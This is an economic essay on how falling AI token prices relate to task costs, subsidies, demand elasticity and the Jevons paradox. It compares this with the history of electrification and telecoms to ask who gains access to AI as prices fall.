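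Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates a similar average from its American customers' purchases. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the price in September at 68 cents per million tokens, 41 per cent below its March peak of $1.15. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports 48 cents for OpenAI, down 38 per cent since the start of August, and 90 cents for Anthropic, down 22 per cent. Both companies had cut prices, including an 80 per cent cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

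Some of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September. But at Ramp's April prices of $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a shift of that size lowers the average price by only about 4 per cent. Price cuts and changes in how customers used the models must explain most of the rest.

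One such change is caching. When a program repeatedly sends a model the same long document, the provider can store the processed text and charge much less to reuse it. In April 2026 businesses paid 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a list price of $3, and an article in the Star-Telegram attributes the gap to caching. Agents constantly reread their own earlier steps, so as their use grows, cached tokens lower the average price. A customer who sends new text with every request saves little from caching.

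What customers get for each token can also change. Anthropic adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for its latest models in 2026, and Josh Bersin's *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* (2026) notes that this could raise customers' costs. If a tokenizer splits the same page into 20 per cent more tokens, the page costs 20 per cent more at the same price per token. An index of coding work by Claude Opus 4.6 between February and April 2026, which the aggregator Backlist summarises, also suggested that customers were getting less work per token than before.

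### A cheaper token and a task that costs the same

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measure the price of AI as the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a software company replaces an older chatbot with an agent to fix a bug in its program. The agent runs on a newer, cheaper model, but it reads more of the code and tests its own work.

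| | Older chatbot | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per working repair | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The price of a token has fallen by 80 per cent, but each working repair still costs $1.

The company may still be better off. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, each check adds $5. The chatbot needs two attempts on average for each success, so a working repair costs $11. The agent needs one and a quarter attempts, so a working repair costs $7.25. All of the saving comes from fewer checks. If the agent's tokens then became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall only to about $6.33, because inference, like the fuel in an electricity bill, has become a small part of the cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article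 similarly argued that retries and human approval should make the cost of finished work fall far more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third of the earlier model's.

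### Hardware, algorithms and margins

Inference can get cheaper for buyers because computing costs less, algorithms need less of it, or sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by comparing price declines across all models with those for open-weight models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They used earlier research by Epoch AI, which put the fall in the cost of a given amount of computing at 30 per cent a year. They attributed the rest of the fall in open-weight prices to better algorithms, and any faster fall across all models to shrinking margins.

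| Yearly fall in price, 2024 to 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Smaller margins | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithms account for the largest part of the decline on both tests, and the two estimates nearly agree. This broad category covers distillation, designs that use only part of a model for each token, faster ways of generating text, and training that teaches a model to reason in fewer words.

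The figures for margins are much less certain. They depend on the gap between two trends, both with wide error ranges, and that gap may instead reflect leading developers improving their algorithms faster than the makers of open models. Shrinking margins also cannot keep lowering prices 2.5-fold a year. If a company keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for inference, a single 2.5-fold price cut brings its price down to the cost of running the model. This may help explain why the fastest price declines Epoch AI found last only for the first months.

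### Chip rents rose while token prices fell

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies can rent by the hour. Phillips reported in November that rents had risen during 2026 while token prices fell (*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from only 36 listings, was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). In November, the average price of model use fell by 39 per cent from October while rents rose again (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026).

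Phillips concluded that the industry's costs were "underwater" relative to its prices, and increasingly so. Rising chip rents and falling token prices do not establish that by themselves, because chips are rented by the hour and AI companies sell tokens. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and produces 5 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost 50 cents. If the rent rises to $3 and better software doubles the output, a million tokens cost 30 cents. Rents can rise while token prices fall for years without anybody losing money, provided that the output of each chip grows fast enough. Phillips's evidence does show that demand for chips stayed strong even as the price of their output dropped.

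The split in the table above assumes that hardware gets 30 per cent cheaper every year, so rising chip rents make it a less reliable guide to 2026. A company that buys newer chips may still get more computing for its money, but one that rents older chips at higher prices does not, and it can cut its own prices only through better algorithms or smaller margins.

### How far investors hold prices down

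When Roodman and Bye published their figures, a reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors were covering AI companies' losses and that including those losses would make the price curve much flatter. Anthropic's projections for 2025 allow a rough test. The company expected to spend about $9.7 billion and earn $4.5 billion in revenue, so it would have needed prices about 2.2 times higher to cover its costs, assuming customers bought the same amount. If AI prices covered all costs five years ago and every seller now falls short by as much as Anthropic expected to, the price needed to cover costs has fallen 11-fold a year, compared with 13-fold for actual prices. Even if today's prices covered only a tenth of costs, the rate would still be about 8-fold. A subsidy lowers the price level but makes little difference to the trend over five years of such steep falls.

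Over a few months, subsidies can account for an entire fall in price. The average price that Ramp's customers paid roughly halved between early spring and late October 2026, and a company willing to lose money could cut its prices that much without any technical progress. Epoch AI's method may also be more exposed to subsidies than Anthropic's accounts suggest, because it tracks the cheapest seller, who may also be the most heavily subsidised. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note from an investment-data firm, asserts that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders fund the difference.

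Published accounts seldom show whether a given price is below the cost of producing the answer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), but that total includes training as well as inference. Under its 2025 projections, Anthropic's prices as a whole covered the cost of inference.

Heavy subscription users are the clearest exception. Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's most expensive subscription stops making a gross profit at about 5.7 per cent utilisation, and Anthropic's at about 10 per cent. If utilisation means the share of the plan's full allowance used, a subscriber who used all of it would cost OpenAI about 17 times the fee.

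Open-weight models offer a partial check on how much of the fall in prices reflects lower costs. The companies that host them compete to sell an identical product, so they have less reason than a leading developer to lose money to gain market share. Their prices for a given score still fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests that Gundlach and colleagues could measure. Investors may have subsidized some of these hosts too, but a subsidy would have had to grow more than fourfold every year to produce that fall without any reduction in cost.

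## How much more people buy when the price falls

Customers respond to the price they pay, whether better algorithms or investors' money lowered it. How strongly they respond determines whether cheaper inference lowers or raises total spending on AI, and how much more computing the industry has to supply.

### Elasticity and rebound

Price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1 per cent fall in price. If it has the same value, e, at every price, the quantity is

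Q = A × p⁻ᵉ

where p is the price and A covers everything else that affects demand, such as buyers' incomes and the quality of the product. Spending, S, is then

S = p × Q = A × p¹⁻ᵉ

When the price falls, spending falls if e is below one, stays the same if e is exactly one, and rises if e is above one. A tenfold price cut multiplies the quantity bought by 10ᵉ and spending by 10ᵉ⁻¹.

| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price cut | Spending after a tenfold price cut |
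|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as much | 0.50 times as much |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | 1.26 times as much |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as much | 3.16 times as much |

After a second tenfold price cut, spending would be a quarter of its original level if the elasticity were 0.7 and ten times its original level if it were 1.5.

Real elasticities change as prices fall, but the rule holds at each price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies that run on useful computation, proves that spending rises as the price falls wherever elasticity is above one. The paper predicts that demand for inference will meet this condition, on the theory that lower prices make new applications viable, but does not measure the elasticity.

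Rebound is economists' term for the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency. Suppose a new lamp needs half the energy for the same light, so that light costs half as much. With an elasticity of 0.3, people use 1.23 times as much light and 0.62 times as much energy. They save 38 per cent of the energy instead of the 50 per cent they would have saved if they had used the same amount of light, so rebound cancels nearly a quarter of the expected saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much light and 41 per cent more energy. When total use of a resource rises like this even though each use needs less of it, the result is called the Jevons paradox.

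For AI the resource is computing, and spending is an imperfect guide to how much of it is used. If a seller halves its price by accepting a smaller margin, each token still needs as much computing as before. At an elasticity of 0.7, customers would then spend 19 per cent less but buy 1.6 times as many tokens, which would require 1.6 times as much computing.

### Coal, light and computers

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the paradox in *The Coal Question* in 1865. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption, and that "the very contrary is the truth". In his best example, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet their total use of coal rose tenfold, which implies that they were making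 some thirty times as much iron. But railways and steamships would have needed much more iron at any price, so the figures do not isolate the effect of cheaper production.

Jevons also calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. He meant this as proof that such growth could not last, and he was right that it would not. British output peaked in 1913 and was below 200 million tons in 1961, although there was still plenty of coal in the ground.

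Light has the longest record. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that between 1800 and 2000 the price of light in Britain fell by a factor of more than 3,000. Use per person rose 6,500-fold, so the average Briton spent a little over twice as much on light in 2000 as in 1800, after inflation. Income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell by about 86%.

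Dividing the logarithm of 6,500 by the logarithm of 3,000 gives an elasticity of 1.1, but this attributes two centuries of growth in the use of light entirely to price. If each 1 per cent rise in income also added 1 per cent to the use of light, income would account for a factor of 15 and price for the remaining 430, which gives an elasticity of about 0.76. Fouquet and Pearson allowed for income in a later study and found that the price elasticity changed over time. It rose to a peak of about 1.7 in the nineteenth century, when gas and then better lamps reached people who had lived by candlelight. It fell quickly in the twentieth, as families that could already light every room had little reason to use more light when it became cheaper.

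Rebound in rich countries today is mostly partial. Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found little support for the claim that rebound cancels out the savings from energy efficiency. In a 2013 commentary in *Nature*, they and Matthew Kotchen put the loss from changes in people's behaviour at 5 to 30 per cent of the expected savings, and at no more than 60 per cent once wider effects on the economy are included. Someone who buys a more efficient car will drive only so much more, because fuel is only part of the cost of a journey and the driver's time is limited.

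Demand for computers was more elastic for longer. According to the American national accounts, business investment in computers rose from about $3 billion in 1970 to about $100 billion in 2000. Its share of the economy rose from roughly 0.25 per cent to 1 per cent, although the price of a computer of given power fell steeply almost every year. Over the next decade this investment hardly grew, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Some of the spending had moved to phones and rented computing, so demand for computing in general probably held up better than investment in computers did.

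### Measuring the response in AI

The most careful estimate for AI comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from many companies. For open-weight models hosted by several companies, they estimated how much business a host gains when its price falls relative to another host's price for the same model. Comparing different models would be misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

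Controlling for the date and for measurable features such as speed, but not for differences between models, gave an elasticity of only 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts, and for each model's own changes from day to day, gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The 95 per cent interval for this last estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which covers every case in the table above, from spending that halves after a tenfold price cut to spending that triples.

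Even so, Demirer and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run, because demand must be less elastic for the whole market than for one host. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 112 million, but 8 million of the extra tokens come from its rivals' customers. The market grows by only 4 million tokens. If all ten cut their prices by 10 per cent, none would take customers from the others and each would sell about 104 million, which implies a market elasticity of about 0.4.

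The estimate has other weaknesses. When a customer does not choose a host, OpenRouter's software chooses one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than the customer. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately programmers and young companies. The method measures responses within days, but a company may need months to build a product around a model. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that elasticity is above one over longer periods, which they consider consistent with the very rapid growth in tokens.

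*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, also found a weak response to price across the whole market. Its evidence includes heavy use of expensive models, so this finding may partly reflect the same bias that produced the 0.55 figure. But the study also found that some very cheap and fast models spread into so many tasks that their total use rose sharply.

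A promotion on OpenRouter in 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, customers could buy two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, which took the total discount to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, a third model that OpenAI had launched on the same day as the other two and kept at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. At the larger discounts, spending on Terra would have more than doubled (5.6 × 0.4 = 2.2) and spending on Luna would have risen by about 40 per cent. The implied elasticities are 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

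These are elasticities for single products, and many customers were switching from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, while competitors' share fell by 5.3 points and that of other OpenAI models fell by 1.9. OpenRouter concluded that most of the gain came from rivals. But a rival's share shrinks whenever the total grows, even if its own sales hold steady, and use of most other companies' models rose slightly during the promotion. The discounts may therefore have created more new use than OpenRouter concluded.

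In the six days after the promotion, about 32 per cent of the customers who had used the two models were still using them, but total daily use was 1.38 times as high as during the promotion. Those who stayed must therefore have been much heavier users than those who left. The customers who stayed were also still benefiting from OpenAI's own price cuts.

### What the totals can and cannot show

Google said it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 and 480 trillion a year later. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, puts the growth over two years at 330-fold, or about 18-fold a year, and finds that prices fell almost as fast. If customers had bought all those tokens, Google's revenue from them would have grown little. But Google counts tokens across its products, including the AI summaries above search results, which users do not pay for. That part of the total grew because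 of Google's own decisions, not because customers responded to a lower price.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, while spending grew 8.4-fold and the average price fell by 84 per cent. Dividing the logarithms as before gives an apparent elasticity of 2.2. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports a similar pattern among Ramp's business customers, whose tokens grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. Those figures imply that the average price fell by 58 per cent, more than the 43 per cent Tunguz gives.

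The apparent elasticity fell during the year. OpenRouter's own measure, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose by 39 per cent and spending did not grow. This flat spending means elasticity is approaching one, not zero as Kedrosky (2026) concludes in *Chart of the Day*. At zero, customers would have bought no more tokens and spending would have fallen along with the price.

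EconoTimes reported on 26 November, before the month was over, that paid token use had risen 79 per cent since October while the average price had fallen 39 per cent. Spending had risen 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in October. The article names no source, but the data probably come from OpenRouter. Two days later EconoTimes presented OpenRouter's figures as an extension of these. The two models mentioned in the first article, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, were also the two most used on OpenRouter in the last full week of November, according to *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper.

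The November figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2, since the logarithm of 1.79 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.61 is 1.18. But this doesn't measure how much more people buy because of a price cut, since the average price also depends on what customers choose to buy. Suppose a platform's customers buy 100 million tokens in October at $1 per million. In November they buy another 100 million, again at $1 per million, plus 79 million tokens for a new kind of task from a new model at 10 cents per million. Tokens have risen by 79 per cent and spending by 8 per cent, from $100 to $107.90, while the average price has fallen by 40 per cent. These changes match the reported ones almost exactly, although no seller has changed a price.

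*OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the listed prices of 374 paid models on OpenRouter every day that month. For 83 per cent of the models, the price never changed, and the changes to the rest were split between 129 cuts and 123 rises. This count weights all models equally, so a few cuts to popular models could still have mattered. But tokens were moving to cheap models. 宋 reported that DeepSeek's model alone processed 100 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens in the week ending 29 November. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, launched on 16 November, cost 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) per million input tokens.

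Demand was also growing for reasons other than price, such as better models and new software that uses them. Nobody knows how much token use would have grown in November with no change in price, but if it would have grown by 50 per cent, the fall in price explains only the remaining 19 per cent, and the elasticity is about 0.36.

OpenRouter's data also exclude subscriptions, free models and tokens that customers buy directly from a developer, so when a company moves its existing purchases to OpenRouter, they look like new demand. EconoTimes cautions that token counts do not measure computing, because some models need far more hardware per token than others.

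### New uses and fixed budgets

The theoretical case for high elasticity in AI is that cheap tokens create new uses. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that lower costs make new kinds of work by agents viable, and that the extra demand then leads companies to find more efficient ways of serving it. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that cheaper tokens increase demand for longer reasoning, which models can use to check and refine their answers. In Fortune, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, describes companies running more agents and automating more work as tokens get cheaper, so that total spending rises. OpenAI similarly said that the new Luna and Terra prices make high-volume work economical at a much larger scale.

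Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and an agent that checked each one would catch errors worth 20 cents an invoice on average. A check takes 100,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens it costs 50 cents, so the company does not run the checks. At 50 cents per million it costs 5 cents, and the company starts checking every invoice. Its consumption rises from nothing to a billion tokens a month and its spending from nothing to $500. If the price then falls tenfold again, the company still has only 10,000 invoices, and its bill drops to $50. Demand for this use is extremely elastic around $2 per million tokens and hardly responds to price below that. The elasticity of the whole market therefore depends on how many possible uses are not quite worthwhile at the current price. Demand for light became less elastic in the twentieth century, when few such uses were left.

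*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers whether organisations will evaluate far more of their work once AI makes evaluation cheap, treats rebound as a hypothesis to test. Use may not rise much if the organisation has little unmet demand, if extra evaluations are worth little, if the law or professional rules limit automation, or if staff do not trust the results. Checking and integration may also cost more than inference. If a clerk on $30 an hour spends half a minute confirming each of an AI agent's findings on an invoice, each check costs 25 cents in wages. If catching the errors is worth less than that, the agent would not save money even if tokens were free. *The Headless Firm* also counts the expected cost of mistakes, which grows as companies let agents act instead of only drafting.

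Usage data support the argument about agents. In OpenRouter's data, accounts that behaved like automated agents sent 19 per cent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. In October an average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person, because agents reread their earlier steps. The agent label is based on patterns such as the gaps between requests, and a person may be closely supervising some of these accounts. Price was probably only one cause of the increase, since OpenRouter notes that few developers had models good enough for this work in January and February.

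Demirer and colleagues also found that releasing a cheap model can enlarge the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its growth in use was matched almost one for one by a decline in use of the previous version. But Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to add to total use. So did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in one popular coding application. These are before-and-after comparisons, so another event in the same weeks could have produced the same pattern.

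The main objection to this argument is that customers have budgets. A company that sets aside $10,000 a month for AI will buy twice as many tokens when the price halves, but it will still spend $10,000, so its elasticity is exactly one. OpenRouter's customers came close to an elasticity of one in the autumn of 2026. OpenRouter suggests that developers and businesses may have begun managing their AI costs more carefully as the fashion for using as many tokens as possible faded. But if a company sees good results, it may raise next year's budget, and its yearly response will then be stronger than its monthly one.

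Over several years, the size of the economy limits spending even if individual budgets are flexible. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, prices fall 13-fold a year and elasticity stays at 1.5. Spending then grows 3.6-fold a year and reaches about $17 trillion after four years, more than half of the American economy's current annual output. At an elasticity of 1.1, it would grow by 29 per cent a year and reach about $280 billion over the same period. Like Jevons's 2,607 million tons of coal, $17 trillion is too large to be reached, so either prices must fall more slowly or elasticity must drop towards one.

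### New users and heavier users

Total AI use can rise because more people use it or because existing users use it more, with different consequences. Most of the recent growth in paid tokens seems to come from heavier use by existing users. In November 2026 agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but 21 per cent of its requests. OpenRouter's data cover developers and businesses, so they are weak evidence of how many ordinary people started using AI.

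Heavy users get most of the direct financial gain from a price cut. A firm that buys 10 billion tokens a month at $1 per million saves $5,000 a month when the price halves, even if it buys no more. Someone who starts buying a million tokens a month at the new price gains at most 50 cents a month, because they were not willing to pay $1. This understates the value of access to people with little money, who might value a service highly but be unable to pay for it.

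Prices also fell furthest for automated use. Between the first full week of January 2026 and the week of 9 November, the average price per million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $1.00 to 12 cents for agents and from 82 cents to 41 cents for people. Caching explains part of the difference, since an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. Many agents also switched to cheap open-weight models. Companies with engineers who can set up agents benefit from both, unlike a person who types a few questions a day.

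A lower price widens access directly when it brings in new users. If only existing customers use more, access may not widen, although the people they serve can benefit if the savings reach them as cheaper or better products. Sellers' revenue rises in either case if elasticity is above one, and a larger market can also support larger fixed costs. If elasticity is below one, customers spend only part of their savings on extra tokens, so sellers' combined revenue shrinks and it becomes harder for several of them to pay for training new models.

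## Who gains access when prices fall

A price cut brings in new users only if the price was keeping them out. Most American farmers in the early twentieth century lacked electricity because no power line reached them, and cheaper electricity did not change that.

### Electricity on American farms

The real price of electricity for American households fell by more than four fifths between 1902 and 1930. Yet in 1935, 53 years after the first central power station opened, only 10.9 per cent of farms had central power. RFD-TV, a rural television network, puts the urban share at around 90 per cent. Nearly 95 per cent of rural French families and 85 per cent of rural Danish ones already had central power, so the technology was not the obstacle. French farmers tended to live in villages, which shortened the lines, and the French state had subsidised rural networks since the 1920s.

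American utilities estimated that a power line to farms could cost as much as $2,000 a mile, or more than $30,000 in 2020 dollars, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Dozens of houses shared each mile of line in a town, compared with a few farms in the country. The table shows the monthly cost per customer of the line alone, assuming 50 houses or three farms per mile.

| Customer | Cost of a mile of line | Loan | Monthly cost per customer |
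|---|---|---|---|
| House in town | $2,000 | 20 years at 6% | $0.29 |
| Farm | $2,000 | 20 years at 6% | $4.84 |
| Farm | $2,000 | 25 years at 3% | $3.19 |
| Farm | $1,000 | 25 years at 3% | $1.60 |

A farm that used 50 kilowatt-hours a month at 6 cents each would have paid $3 for the power and $4.84 for the line, which it would have owed even if the power had been free. The encyclopedia entry *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941* attributes the failure of private companies' early rural schemes to their neglect of the cost of lines.

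Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act a year later. The agency made low-interest loans, mainly to farmer-owned cooperatives, to build lines and help wire homes. Its engineers also simplified the lines and brought their cost below $1,000 a mile. In the table, cheaper credit and cheaper lines together cut a farm's monthly payment by two thirds.

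*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) estimated the effects of rural electrification loans by relating changes within American counties during the 1930s to the loans each county received. The number of electrified farm homes in the country doubled within five years. The loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent declines in land values, but did much less for the rest of the local economy. Farmers usually had to organise a cooperative to get a loan, so the counties that borrowed most may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their farms.

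Borrowers repaid nearly all the loans and the programme cost taxpayers relatively little, although the low interest rates had looked like a large subsidy at the start. Most farmers who joined could evidently afford electricity once somebody had financed the line. By the early 1980s more than 98 per cent of farms had electricity. The cooperatives also gave farmers ownership of the local wires, although many still bought their power from private companies.

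### Phones and the internet in poor countries

Mobile phones need no wire to each house, and they spread through poor countries without an equivalent of the US Rural Electrification Administration. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions for every hundred people in 2000 and about 80 in 2020, although many people hold more than one.

Mobile phones spread to poorer customers partly because calls became cheaper, but prepaid service and cheap handsets also helped. A monthly contract suits customers with a steady income and a bank account. With prepaid service, a customer buys a few minutes of credit from a kiosk for cash, and the phone company needs no credit check because it has already been paid. In 2005 Motorola won an industry contract to supply phones for less than $40 each.

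Internet use followed, rising from 16 per cent of the world's population to over 70 per cent in two decades, according to the World Bank. The ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent, are now online. But the share is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones, and about 82 per cent in cities compared with 63 per cent in rural areas.

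Mobile networks of 3G or better reach 97 per cent of the world's population, so about 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people who are offline live within range of one. Many of them have no device. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, and many of those phones cannot run a modern app.

The price of a mobile data connection still matters. The median price of a basic plan is 1.2 per cent of average income worldwide but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries, about three times the widely used target of 2 per cent. In a country with an average income of $1,200 a year, 6.1 per cent is about $6 a month, or about 12 per cent of income for someone earning half the average.

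### Counting the users of AI

Estimates of who uses AI come largely from companies that sell it, and Microsoft's have the widest coverage. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft takes anonymised data from its own products and scales them up to the population aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies, adjusting for the devices people use and for internet access. This gives an estimate of the share of that population who used a generative AI product during a given period.

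The second-quarter figures below come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition of Microsoft's report. The other figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North is broadly the richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
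|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the Global North and the Global South over the year. Microsoft describes the gap between them as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed even though AI became much cheaper.

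Income does not fully explain the differences between countries. The United States, home of the leading developers, ranks only 21st, at 33.0 per cent. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 per cent, according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency. Thailand is at 13.4 per cent.

Microsoft's method is weakest where people go online only by phone, because its data come from its own products and it has to infer the rest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The total number of users is also uncertain. The worldwide figure of 18.8 per cent amounts to about a billion people, while the World Bank's *Making AI work*, a blog post from June 2026, puts the number of monthly users at over 3 billion. Different definitions of a user may explain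 some of the gap, and a count of accounts or devices would include many people more than once.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which covers only Claude, divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use per working-age person equals the world average. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. India ranks second in total use, behind the United States, which has 21.6 per cent, but only because India has so many people.

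The index counts use rather than people, so one programmer with fifty conversations counts as much as fifty people with one each. It also leaves out everyone who prefers another company's chatbot. Anthropic (2026) has since separated conversations from use through its programming interface. In April 2026 it also began surveying Claude's users about how AI affects their work, but the survey cannot reach people who have no access to Claude.

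OpenAI's data are more encouraging. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that weekly users have multiplied fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, health and education. An earlier study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (abstract reproduced by The Living Library) also found higher growth in lower-income countries, and estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

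Fast relative growth is easier from a low starting point. If ChatGPT use rises tenfold in one country, from 0.5 to 5 per cent of adults, and threefold in another, from 10 to 30 per cent, the gap between them grows from 9.5 to 25 percentage points. Microsoft's finding of a widening gap and OpenAI's finding of fast growth in poor countries can therefore both be correct.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which infers gender from first names, reports that users with typically feminine names now account for over half of use. The figures leave out under-18s and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. They also cover only the consumer plans, excluding business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Companies buy most of their heavy use through these excluded products, so the omitted use is probably less evenly spread.

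Frequency of use can also rise without any new users. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but people who already used AI every week could account for much of the increase.

### Barriers that cheaper tokens leave in place

Microsoft compares AI use with access to the things it requires, such as electricity and the internet. In the Global South, 88.9 per cent of people have electricity and 65.7 per cent have internet access, compared with 98.1 and 90.1 per cent in the North. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 31 per cent of internet users in the North use AI, and about 23 per cent in the South.

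If the same share of people were online in the South as in the North, and 23 per cent of them still used AI, the share of Southerners using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent. That would close nearly half of the gap. This is a rough estimate, and probably a high one. People who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online, so a smaller share of them would take up AI. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate AI use, so part of the relationship between the two is built into its figures.

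Inference costs much less than getting online. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered PhD-level science questions for $0.0004 each, so ten questions a day would cost 12 cents a month. The mobile data plan in the example above cost about $6. Cutting the price of inference by another 90 per cent would save this person 11 cents a month, while cutting the price of data by 10 per cent would save 60 cents.

Even people who are online may lack the skills to use AI well or a chatbot that works in their language. After adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* still found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from. The same question can also cost more in some languages, because tokenizers trained mostly on English split some other scripts into several times as many tokens.

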